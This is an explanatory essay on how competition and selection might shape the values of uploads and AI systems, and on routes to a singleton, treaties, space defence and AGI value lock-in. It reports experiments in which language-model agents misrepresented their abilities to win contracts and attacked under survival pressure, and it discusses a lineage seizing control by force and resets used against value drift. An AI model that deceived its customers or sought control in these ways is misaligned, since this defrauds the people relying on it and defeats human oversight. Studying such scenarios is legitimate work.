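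Over ten runs of that market, average token use fell from 309 to 160 per sum. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market put no price on it. The agents that wrote less skipped the working. In a second market, which fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, so rewording the prompts did not cause the fall in accuracy in the first market.

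Few real customers would keep paying for wrong sums, and a buyer who cared about accuracy could easily check the sums and add a fine for errors. Consciousness and enjoyment are more vulnerable to competition, because a buyer has no commercial reason to pay more for a worker that enjoys its work.

### A 1,024-fold difference

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing, if they keep their consciousness and their interest in things worth doing for their own sake. They compete with fitness-maximisers, agents that devote themselves entirely to whatever spreads their kind. A fitness-maximiser need not think about fitness. For example, an upload that loves work and dislikes holidays would be one if working without holidays were the quickest way to multiply.

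Suppose that two lineages of copies start at the same size. The fitness-maximisers double every month. The eudaemonic lineage spends part of its income on leisure and so grows a tenth more slowly, at 0.9 doublings a month. After 100 months:

fitness-maximisers / eudaemonic agents = 2^100 / 2^90 = 2^10 = 1,024

A difference that would be hard to notice in the first month reduces one side from half of the population to about a thousandth in a little over eight years. If the lineages doubled weekly, the same decline would take under two years.

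A eudaemonic lineage that has fallen to a thousandth of the population may have either grown or shrunk in absolute numbers. If there were room for everyone, it would have grown by a factor of 2^90, or about 10^27, and would be losing only its share, though no supply of computers could support that growth. If the number of computers were fixed and the faster lineage could outbid the slower one for them, the eudaemonic agents would be down to about one five-hundredth of their original number and still shrinking. Bostrom separates the two cases and thinks even the milder one disastrous, because the fitness-maximisers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. That judgement depends on how one values lives that never come to exist. Someone who mainly wants the existing eudaemonic agents to be left alone could be content with secure property rights, if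 anyone could guarantee them.

### What a singleton could do about it

One way to protect eudaemonic agents would be to stop fitness-maximisers from arising. Thorough checking can practically eliminate random errors when software is copied. But agents also change by learning, adding new capacities and combining modules, and a society that banned all of these would stagnate. Prevention would also come too late, because some living people would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to do it, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

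He therefore proposes to change what succeeds. Laws and institutions already help to decide which kinds of agent prosper, so a society could arrange them in favour of the kinds it values. His tools include:

- taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds and activities, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the largest gains;
- restricting what non-eudaemonic entities may own;
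- enforcing property rights, so that productive agents cannot rob the others;
- banning the creation of the most dangerous types, such as agents with psychopathic tendencies or values hostile to humans.

Most fitness-maximisers could stay, and many would do useful work that made eudaemonic agents richer. Only those that threatened to take over the eudaemonic agents' niche would be a problem.

Bostrom gives two reasons, besides theft, why a free market may not be enough to preserve eudaemonic lives, even though people who value them can spend their own money on them. First, values may drift, so that eudaemonic agents occasionally become fitness-maximisers or create some, and nothing ensures that as many agents change in the other direction. One of his suggestions is a safety pact, in which an upload authorises a trusted copy of itself to undo changes that the original would not have approved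 beforehand. Second, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, so a million people may all want it and each leave the others to pay for it.

The two lineages show roughly how much growth a state would give up to protect eudaemonic agents. While the lineages are of equal size, a government could take 0.05 doublings' worth of growth a month from the fitness-maximisers and give it to the eudaemonic agents. Both lineages would then grow at 0.95 doublings a month and stay equal in size. A neighbouring state with only fitness-maximisers and no such tax would still double every month, so after 100 months its size relative to the first state would have grown by a factor of 2^5, or 32. The state gives up less growth if eudaemonic agents are a smaller share of its population. If they make up a tenth, a levy of 0.01 doublings is enough, and the neighbour only doubles its relative size in 100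 months.

Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could control this selection. A local power can control selection inside its borders, but it still competes with other powers, and those that sacrifice growth fall behind. Leaders who foresee this may give up their eudaemonic policies long before a rival overruns them.

Even a war over resources might end in a singleton, formed by the victorious alliance. Advanced agents, unlike human politicians, might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, and the coalitions would have to bargain for recruits. Some eudaemonic agents could then secure a place on the winning side and be permanently safe. Bostrom would prefer to reach a singleton without the war.

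Bostrom's conclusion follows only if protection always slows growth and the larger power can use its size to control the smaller. A state that could hold its territory with few resources, or that had an effective treaty with its rivals, might lose only its share of the total. Bostrom also treats what anyone should do now as a separate question, since a singleton could turn out to be oppressive. The fitness-maximisers would also remain inside his singleton, so the taxes would have to keep working for as long as it exists.

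### Copies that accept deletion

Bostrom treats uploads mostly as self-interested individuals. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of one person could compete as a unit. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

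Much of a superorganism's advantage comes from having members that do not mind being deleted. People work far better when fresh than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for any task that takes less than about an hour. The group could also try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the software itself, then keep the best results and delete the failures. A self-interested copy would want to escape such a scheme.

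Some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third of the main group accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. For someone with that view, deletion may be no worse than a night out they cannot remember. Others might put a cause above their own lives. In Shulman's example, a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies of her carried on with her plans.

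Deletion also limits value drift. Copies start with identical motives but slowly diverge as they have different experiences. Replacing each copy after a brief period of work with a fresh copy of the saved original keeps this divergence from building up. In Lewontin's terms, this removes the heritable variation within a lineage, so selection can act only on differences between lineages. Where wages are close to subsistence, a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the rest for computing power, so Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

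Countries that ban them could face the same pressure from countries that don't. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. No population of self-interested individuals would accept that loss, but a superorganism could regard it as routine, because it could replace its members as soon as it had built new hardware from the spoils.

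A superorganism could preserve the aims of the person who supplied the saved state indefinitely, and those aims might include art, friendship and good company. But they would have little place in the copies' own lives. A copy that begins an hour's work in perfect condition and vanishes at the end never needs a holiday, so its life would be all work and no fun, even if its lineage were working towards a future full of leisure. Shulman also expects competing lineages to take risks with their values. If an alteration raises output but carries some risk of madness or changed motives, lineages that refuse it may be unable to pay for their hardware.

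For this reason he thinks that emulations would try to form a singleton before they spread through space. One lineage might take control by force and staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies that never drift from its ideology. Several lineages could also form a singleton by agreement. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams with access to everyone's territory. Regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets home, and any member of a team could report a violation. Shulman acknowledges that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, so he recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations with great care.

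Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that sharing values pays on a large scale. Evolution and business both produce strong loyalty in small units and much less in big ones. A brain is better integrated than a species, and a team is better integrated than a nation. Parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions tend to acquire different values, and finding and removing the differences may be expensive. Short-lived copies of one central emulation would also innovate less, because there may be no easy way to merge what they learn from different jobs into one mind. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains without requiring shared values or short-lived copies of a central emulation. A copy could agree, before it exists, to a life that ends when it can no longer pay for itself.

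These are good reasons to doubt that one lineage would take over a varied economy. They apply less to a singleton formed by treaty, because inspectors and police need to be predictable and can leave innovation to others. But identical copies have another weakness, because whatever breaks one may break them all.

### Millidge's case for competition

Bostrom and Shulman both expect unrestrained competition to be bad for most of what people value. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that competition produced human values. Human ancestors were under severe Malthusian pressure for most of their history, yet their descendants still love their friends and play games. If the theory implies that such pressure eliminates all such values, part of the theory must be wrong.

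Millidge uses plankton as an example of how competition can fail to produce uniformity. They live on sunlight in a nearly featureless ocean with no surplus, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the others. He attributes this partly to diminishing returns and partly to limited energy, since an organism that devotes more energy to one ability has less for the rest. New species also create openings for others. His main explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one species is very successful, other species evolve to exploit or resist it, which erodes its advantage.

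The 1,024-fold result leaves this out, because it assumes that the faster lineage keeps the same advantage however common it becomes. Suppose instead that the advantage shrinks as the lineage spreads, reaches zero at 90% of the population and reverses above that. The leisured lineage would then settle at 10% of the population. This can happen even under Malthusian conditions. But the mechanism protects whatever is rare and different, which need not be eudaemonic. A market could contain a thousand types of unconscious module, just as an ocean full of varied plankton may contain nothing that anyone values for its own sake.

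Millidge therefore needs a further argument that competition produces values and not just variety. A group that cooperates can beat the same number of individuals fighting alone, so selection favours traits that hold groups together. In his account, affection makes people useful to their friends in hard times, anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy helps stop anyone from becoming too powerful. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Societies then turn what they have learned about cooperation into rules, such as those against theft and murder, and teach them to each generation. AI systems that competed under similar conditions might arrive at similar rules.

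He lists six conditions for this to happen and several ways in which AI systems might not meet them:

| Condition | Why cooperative values depend on it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one agent | One system could become stronger than all the rest together |
| Mutual gains | Trade leaves both sides better off | Agents with a single fixed goal each may have little to trade |
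| Cheating that others must prevent | Many values exist to deter cheats | Agents that can read each other's minds may have no need for such values |
| Memory and reputation | Agents that will meet again have reason to behave | Better memories would strengthen this |
| Good communication | Diplomacy requires it | Direct exchange of mental states would strengthen this |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow general rules because working out each case costs too much | Agents might calculate every time whether cheating pays |

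The right-hand column shows how easily agents could cooperate without holding values such as honesty. Perfect monitoring would produce a great deal of cooperation and remove the need for honesty as a virtue. Agents with enough computing power might never cheat, but only because they calculated each time that cheating would not benefit them. They might also merge instead of trading, in which case theories about separate agents would no longer apply.

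### Testing the conditions

Some readers of Millidge's transcript objected that having a useful habit is different from caring about something. One commenter recalled that as a child he learned to ask his parents for lifts, then dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. An agent that cooperates because cooperation has helped it so far might drop its allies just as quickly. People often stay loyal to friends who can no longer help them, because evolution gave them the attachment itself rather than a calculation of its benefits. Competition among AI systems might produce such attachments too, but it could also produce capable planners that act friendly only when that benefits them. Millidge gives no reason in the talk to expect the attachments. Another reader argued, much as Bostrom does, that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only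 corporations would be dead.

Cooperation among AI systems could also leave humans out. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models mathematically when selection would favour AI lineages that help people. Helping slows a lineage's own growth, and if the benefits make humanity as a whole more prosperous, rival lineages share in them without helping. Selection can therefore favour helpfulness through rewards that go specifically to the helpers, but not through general human prosperity. Copies in one lineage run on the same trained model and often the same machines, so a single fault may disable many of them at once. If people then restore the systems that have treated them well before the others, helping people works like insurance, slowing the lineage's growth in normal times but saving it in a disaster.

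This effect disappears under fairly ordinary conditions. Lo and Zhao find that when restoration is all people have to offer, selection favours no helpfulness if people are too poor at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, even among lineages that cannot recover alone. It also favours none if lineages can restore themselves well enough, even when people judge perfectly. A growing AI population can have a similar effect by spreading limited human help over more copies. People may also stop judging, since judging takes effort and everyone shares the results. In some cases a little helpfulness survives, but too little to stop the human population from declining. The model contains no data about real systems, and its results depend on people doing the repairs. Hendrycks noted that the weaker party needs something to offer, and the model suggests adding to Millidge's list that this party must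 also be able to withhold it from those who treat it badly.

Experiments with language models give mixed support to the idea that the type of competition matters. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated world without telling them how to behave. When they had to compete for survival, attacks made up between 9% and 14% of their actions, even at moderate pressure. When they all survived and competed only for mates, the attacks stopped. The models probably learned much of this behaviour from human writing, so the contrast is better evidence of how they respond to circumstances than of what selection would produce.

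The model that agents are built on can matter as much as the rules they compete under. In an experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game of giving for ten generations, with the most successful half surviving each generation. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions, and the agents learned to win by misrepresenting what they could do. As Millidge's conditions imply, reputation might have stopped them, but only if their customers had been able to discover the misrepresentation and remember it.

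### From many minds back to one

Millidge also considers how very successful cooperation could lead to a singleton. Ancient empires stopped growing largely because their rulers had to send out generals and tax collectors who might put their own interests first. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. Without the usual difficulties of coordination, minds might join into much larger super-minds, as single cells once joined into animals. At some point everyone could be better off joining than staying outside, and the result would be a singleton. Millidge calls this a fixed point because a world that reaches it is unlikely to leave it.

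This resembles Shulman's account except in where the values come from. A superorganism inherits its values from one saved mind, while a super-mind that grows by recruitment has to offer terms that newcomers will accept. Millidge therefore expects the super-mind to hold values that many minds can share, and he compares this to the spread of liberal societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The comparison works only for recruits with some bargaining power. An agent that can neither resist nor contribute has no say in the terms, and humans might be in that position.

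Selection would also continue if minds joined together into a super-mind. Millidge predicts "mind cancer", in which some members begin to reproduce for themselves at the expense of the whole. Shulman's resets and Bostrom's taxes and bans would be possible defences.

A harsher reply to the hope that competition will preserve values appeared in 2026. Suppose that many agents of roughly equal and very high intelligence, drawn at random from all possible designs, have to compete under Malthusian conditions. There are reasons to expect the friendly ones to win. For example, the world already rewards systems that work well with people, and sophisticated agents might find ways to honour bargains. But on this view, ruthless strategies would win by default and humanity would be doomed. If so, equal power alone would not be enough to preserve values, since this setting meets Millidge's condition of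 equal power about as well as any could. However, the reply does not show that ruthless agents could beat coalitions formed to stop them, which Millidge disputes.

The same reply gives a reason to doubt that such a contest is coming. Leading models cost so much to build that only a few firms can afford them, so developers will probably explore only a small fraction of the possible designs. The first superintelligence would then be developed from today's commercial models, and its goals would depend mostly on how those firms had trained it. The crowded world could still come about if people released agents that keep learning after deployment, or gave them capital and let them operate independently in the economy.

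## World government, agreement or strong defence: Assadi's three ways out

Bostrom thought that only a singleton could control the kind of selection he feared. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi adds two alternatives. Rival powers might agree to restrain themselves, or each might be so hard to conquer that it could ignore the others. Without a world government or one of these alternatives, Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

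A future is evolutionary to the extent that it departs from what the dominant powers would have chosen if they could have steered events, so it need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does a future full of markets and elections that somebody set up on purpose. Assadi also leaves out human extinction, although rivalry could cause that too.

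### What happened with farming

Assadi's historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no means of making such a choice together.

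The example shows that competition can spread a way of life that is worse for the people living it, but not that the result is permanent, since industry later transformed farming societies. Assadi describes two ways a future result might last. Technology might stop advancing, so that whatever practices were winning at that point kept winning. Or competition might change what people want, so that when a later generation finally got the chance to choose, it would choose using values that competition had already altered.

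Competition looks weaker today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and their rivals haven't driven them out despite the resulting pollution and illness. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) calls the present an "age of spandrels", after the biological term for by-products that selection did not favour for their own sake. Most art, music and scientific ideas do little to help people leave more descendants. Ideas compete for attention and so adapt to human brains, but the brains themselves hardly change.

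Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. The first resembles Bostrom's Malthusian argument about uploads. People can afford costly practices because they live far above subsistence, but a rising population could end that once wealth stops growing. This assumes that some group keeps multiplying even then, which is less obvious for humans, whose birth rates are falling, than for copied software. The second reason is that technology now changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to spread, and they would have time to if progress slowed. Even with a 1% advantage, a variant needs hundreds of generations to spread, and few modern institutions have had even one generation of stable technology.

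### World government

A world government, in Assadi's sense, would hold a monopoly on legitimate force throughout human civilisation, including any colonies. It could forbid practices that help whoever adopts them but that hardly anyone wants everyone to adopt. This would make it possible to choose the future, though the government might fail to use its power.

Bostrom pointed to the historical growth of human societies into larger units. There are parallels in nature, where Tomasik argues that competition and cooperation both recur. Organisms crowd out, eat or parasitise one another. But cells have also joined into bodies, single cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* band together when food runs short, and workers in some ant supercolonies help queens they aren't related to.

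In most of these cases, competition continued elsewhere. Bodies compete with other bodies, and citizens of one state still compete for money, votes and status. So the biological record supports a prediction of one final unit no more than the historical record does. Tomasik leaves open whether the process will end in a world government.

Governments might voluntarily create a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency already helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build weapons. But it cannot use force against a country that defies it. A body that could do so in every field would be a world government. Assadi also warns against considering only existing institutions. Someone asking in the year 600 who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared Persia with Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

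Conquest is the other route, and uneven economic growth could make it possible. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%. Its output would have to grow about 108-fold relative to everyone else's, which would take about 235 years if it grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, or less than 50 years with a 10-point gap.

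The obvious obstacle is that several countries might speed up at nearly the same time. William MacAskill is less worried about this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects advanced AI to make growth feed on itself so strongly that a small lead could soon become a decisive one. But power is not proportional to wealth. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. Conversely, a country that suddenly became able to block nuclear missiles might conquer the rest without a large economic lead.

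A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time Earth is likely to remain habitable. Bostrom noted that durability would be harmful if the government were bad, and Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that stagnation might even make a global totalitarian state more stable.

### Agreement between rivals

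Groups sometimes solve such problems without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so that everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries have also phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government forcing them to.

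Bargaining often fails, though, even between parties that think clearly and would both gain from a deal. Assadi's explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who starts from the point that war destroys things both sides value. Two states that agree about who would probably win should therefore be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

For example, suppose two states dispute resources worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and both believe the first state has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

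Private information can remove this overlap. If the first state has a secret weapon and puts its chances of winning at 80%, it will not accept less than 70. If the second state does not know about the weapon and thinks the odds are even, it will not concede more than 60. The first state could reveal the weapon, but this might help the second to defeat it. Assadi suggests that cryptography might eventually let a state prove how strong it is without revealing anything else, and that reliable lie detectors might let leaders prove their resolve. Technology could also make deception easier, and he thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

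A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when both sides have full information. Once the first state has 60% of the disputed resources, it is stronger than before and may try to take the rest. No court can hold it to its promise. States could deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they broke the agreement, or they could jointly build robots to enforce it.

Joint construction is also difficult, because one party could hide a way to cheat in the software. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that looked honest but cheated in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes. Some writers expect AI systems to avoid such tricks by reading each other's code, but Assadi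 points out that the workings of a neural network may be about as opaque to other AI systems as a human brain is to us. MacAskill thinks treaties enforced by AI could last indefinitely if researchers learn to read those workings.

Agreement would also be easier if people came to want the same things. They might discover that many political disputes were really about facts, or they might converge on the same moral views after long reflection. Greater wealth might help too, because a rich person gains less from each extra dollar and has more to lose from a fight. Assadi notes that this last argument depends on present human psychology. It seems particularly unsafe here, because long competition might produce agents that never feel they have enough.

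### Whether distance protects

The third way out is a strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers in the Indian Ocean who kept their way of life long after farming had spread across the continents because farmers could not reach their islands. A group in space, if it were patient enough, might compete as hard as any other until it was as safe as those islanders, then use its resources for what it valued. The expansion of the universe will completely separate groups of galaxies in tens of billions of years, but much competition could take place before then.

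Torres argued in *Nautilus* in 2018 that settling space would bring war and might even make human extinction more likely. Colonies would adapt to different environments, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages and religions. Eventually they might be unable to judge one another's intentions, or even to tell whether the others were conscious. Each would arm itself for safety, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat. On Earth, governments break this cycle among their citizens by punishing attackers. No authority could do the same among distant colonies, because a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach a planet 20.4 light years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back.

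Torres does not expect deterrence to replace the missing authority. Among billions of civilisations, a victim might not know whom to punish, and even a peaceful civilisation could have reason to strike first at one that might attack it later. Gwern's *Colder Wars* similarly concludes that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies that human aggression came from natural selection, and that civilisations which had moved beyond biology would leave it behind. This part of his reply is unconvincing, because selection does not need genes. Ćirković himself argues that an AI that aims to make spaceships would easily defeat one that aims to make paperclips and fill the universe with its own values, which would be selection among artificial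 minds.

Ćirković's argument about logistics is stronger. An attacker has to send its forces across interstellar space, while the defender already has its industry, supplies and sensors in place. A desperate defender could also destroy whatever the attacker came to steal. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would be left for anyone wanting more resources, and taking those would require much less effort than a war. Ćirković accepts that a fanatical movement might fight anyway, but thinks it could spread its beliefs more easily by radio. He makes an exception for opponents with very unequal technology, but considers such a gap likely only if one of them is alien.

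Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, delays comparable to those ancient empires coped with. The delays become as hopeless as Torres describes only across a galaxy or between galaxies. Ćirković argues that if diversity leads to war, people would have to suppress it on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach.

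Neither of them worked out in detail how such a war would go. Beren Millidge (2025), who also defends competition as a source of human values, has since tried to do so for two equally advanced civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that known physics holds and considers three kinds of weapon:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning. But the attacker aims by light that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but not much else. A habitat that had changed its speed by only 1 kilometre a second could be almost 17 light years from where the attacker expected it.
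- **Fast projectiles** can steer towards moving targets. At 90% of the speed of light, however, they arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender only needs to nudge them off course.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down when they arrive. They must carry the fuel for this all the way, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than its attacker. Even an AI whose only goal was to have as many paperclips as possible would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

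*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned online critique, objects that Millidge's laser beams would spread out much more than he allows. His own figures support this. He says a telescope that could resolve 1 kilometre in Andromeda would need to be 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, and the same optical limit applies to focusing a laser. A laser array 5,000 kilometres wide, about the size he has in mind, would therefore light up a spot some 3 million kilometres across instead of a few hundred. At the power he assumes, that would still break up a planet like Earth in about a minute. Fixed targets therefore remain in danger, but the correction makes attack more wasteful and so does not undermine his conclusion.

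The conclusion is less reassuring at shorter range. Millidge finds that the defender has only a small advantage in wars between neighbouring stars or between factions that share a galaxy, which are the wars Torres mostly has in mind. Ćirković claims an advantage of orders of magnitude at that range, but admits that there have been no serious strategic studies. For conflicts between present-day states, Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025) argues that space favours whoever seizes the initiative, so the best defence is an immediate counterattack. A civilisation might therefore have to survive a long and dangerous period before distance began to protect it.

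Even then, to stay safe, Millidge's defender would have to abandon fixed bases around stars and spread itself over billions of moving habitats, wasting energy and giving up the densely packed computers that would run fastest. It would be arranging its whole galaxy around a possible attack, so it could not ignore its competitors in the way Assadi's third condition is supposed to allow. It could still spend most of its remaining resources as it liked.

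MacAskill considers what would happen if defence kept its advantage forever. In the past, the advantage that castles and trenches gave defenders ended when somebody invented a better weapon, but such an advantage might last once there was nothing left to invent. Whoever first acquired a star system could then keep it indefinitely, and all later trades and gifts would start from that first division. Star systems would go to whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began if the first to arrive could claim them, or to the richest if governments auctioned them.

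Permanent defence would stop rivals from conquering settled systems but give them a strong reason to rush for the unsettled ones. It would also preserve the results of that competition, so if groups that cared about little except expansion claimed most of the stars, they would keep them.

### The lower bound

Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

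He does not recommend any particular numbers. As an invented example, suppose that each condition fails with probability 0.6, given that the earlier ones have failed. The probability that all three fail is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The later probabilities have to be conditional because the failures may share a cause. For instance, distrust that prevented a world government would probably make treaties harder to reach too.

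The formula gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail. The true probability could be higher, because an evolutionary future could also happen when one of the conditions holds, for example if a world government collapsed. If there were a 10% chance of that kind of failure in the remaining 0.784 of cases, the total would rise to about 0.29. The bound also depends on humanity neither dying out nor losing control to AI first. If there were a 20% chance that one of these happened first, the bound would fall from 0.22 to about 0.17.

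Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. To get the bound below 1%, someone would need to give each condition about an 80% chance of holding even if the earlier ones fail, or be nearly certain of one of them. That is a lot of confidence to have in such speculative conditions.

The premise that an evolutionary future follows once all three conditions have failed is easier to doubt. If such a future were only 50% likely in that case, the invented figures would support a bound of just 0.11. Luck might decide much of the outcome if only a handful of civilisations compete, and several ways of life might survive if many do. Tomasik also discusses a possibility raised by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that agents who care about others but think far enough ahead would pursue resources as hard as selfish ones and so need not lose to them.

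Tomasik agrees that this could keep altruism from disappearing, but he expects it to remain a minority value. He doubts that patience gives altruists much advantage, because selfish agents can also plan shrewdly, and those who expected to live for billions of years would care about the distant future for their own sakes. He guesses that the mix of selfishness and altruism among the powerful will stay roughly as it is today. Even this guess is tentative, because he thinks convincing theoretical arguments are easy to construct for opposite conclusions. He also expects values to change a great deal for reasons unrelated to selection.

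Assadi also argues that if competition really does override people's decisions, it may override a decision to end it. Working towards a world government would also risk global tyranny, so he thinks that promoting agreement between states may be more promising.

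## An AI-run institution built to keep its values

A world government or a treaty could protect values only while it survived and kept its original aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that did both for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not depend on superintelligence.

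Lock-in, in their sense, is an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. Human extinction would be one example. Another would be many independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently impossible. Something locked in may still be able to change in limited ways. For example, a constitution could be locked in even if voters could still amend it, as long as nothing else could change it.

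According to the argument, the institution has to store an exact account of its values, keep the AI systems that run it faithful to that account, and stop anyone or anything from destroying it.

### Storing the values

Written texts record too little of their writers' views to settle questions the writers never foresaw. Nobody can work out, for example, what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions. Founders could save emulations of themselves, or discuss many borderline cases with an AI system until it understood what they wanted. Later officials could then start up the saved mind and ask it about a new problem. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The method would work equally well for very different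 aims, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or maintaining reverence for a particular religion.

The saved mind's data also has to stay intact. Suppose it takes up 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping each year, independently of the others. Over a billion years, each bit would flip about once on average, so a single copy would end up close to random noise.

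The simplest remedy is to keep several copies, compare them once a year and reset every bit to the majority value. With three copies, the institution loses a bit only if two copies of it flip in the same year. There are three ways to choose the two, so:

expected failures = 3 × (10^-9)^2 × 10^15 bits × 10^9 years = 3 × 10^6

Three million wrong bits might or might not matter in a store of that size, but extra copies reduce the number very quickly.

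| Copies | Flips in one year that defeat the vote | Expected failures in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 × 10^-11 |

With seven copies, the chance of even one wrong bit is about 1 in 29 billion. More efficient codes need less storage for the same reliability. Computers can similarly check their calculations by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

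These numbers are this small only if the errors are independent. A design fault or a bad software update could corrupt all seven copies in the same year, and an eighth copy of the same kind would not help. If such an event had a one-in-a-billion chance each year, then over a billion years the institution would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one. Finnveden and colleagues would keep copies in many distant places and replace any that failed, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. Deliberate acts are the harder problem, because an attacker can change every copy in the same way or change the program that counts the votes.

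### Keeping the AI systems faithful

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but not that a program which learns will keep the same aims. Any AI system that governs a changing world has to learn.

The founders would first need AI systems that shared the institution's aims. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to achieve this reliably, but they think the founders would face an easier problem than today's developers do. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban less careful systems that might outcompete its own. If people never solve even this easier problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with the wrong aims to take control, rather than ordinary politics to return.

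The next problem is value drift. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can shift them. The same may be true of AGI. If an AI system instead kept its goals in a separate file, error correction could protect the file and little else would be necessary. Goals also depend on concepts, so an order to protect democracy might come to mean something else if the system's idea of a citizen changed.

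One remedy is the regular reset that Shulman describes for emulations. If each day's work gave an AI system a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring different aims, it would have about a 31% chance of having drifted after a thousand years. If the institution restored it from the saved original every night, the chance that it had drifted on any given day would never exceed one in a million. But the system would also forget whatever it learned that day. For jobs that need long experience, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervisors who know less about the work and so have had less opportunity to drift. These supervisors might not be able to judge every action, but they could block a catastrophic one.

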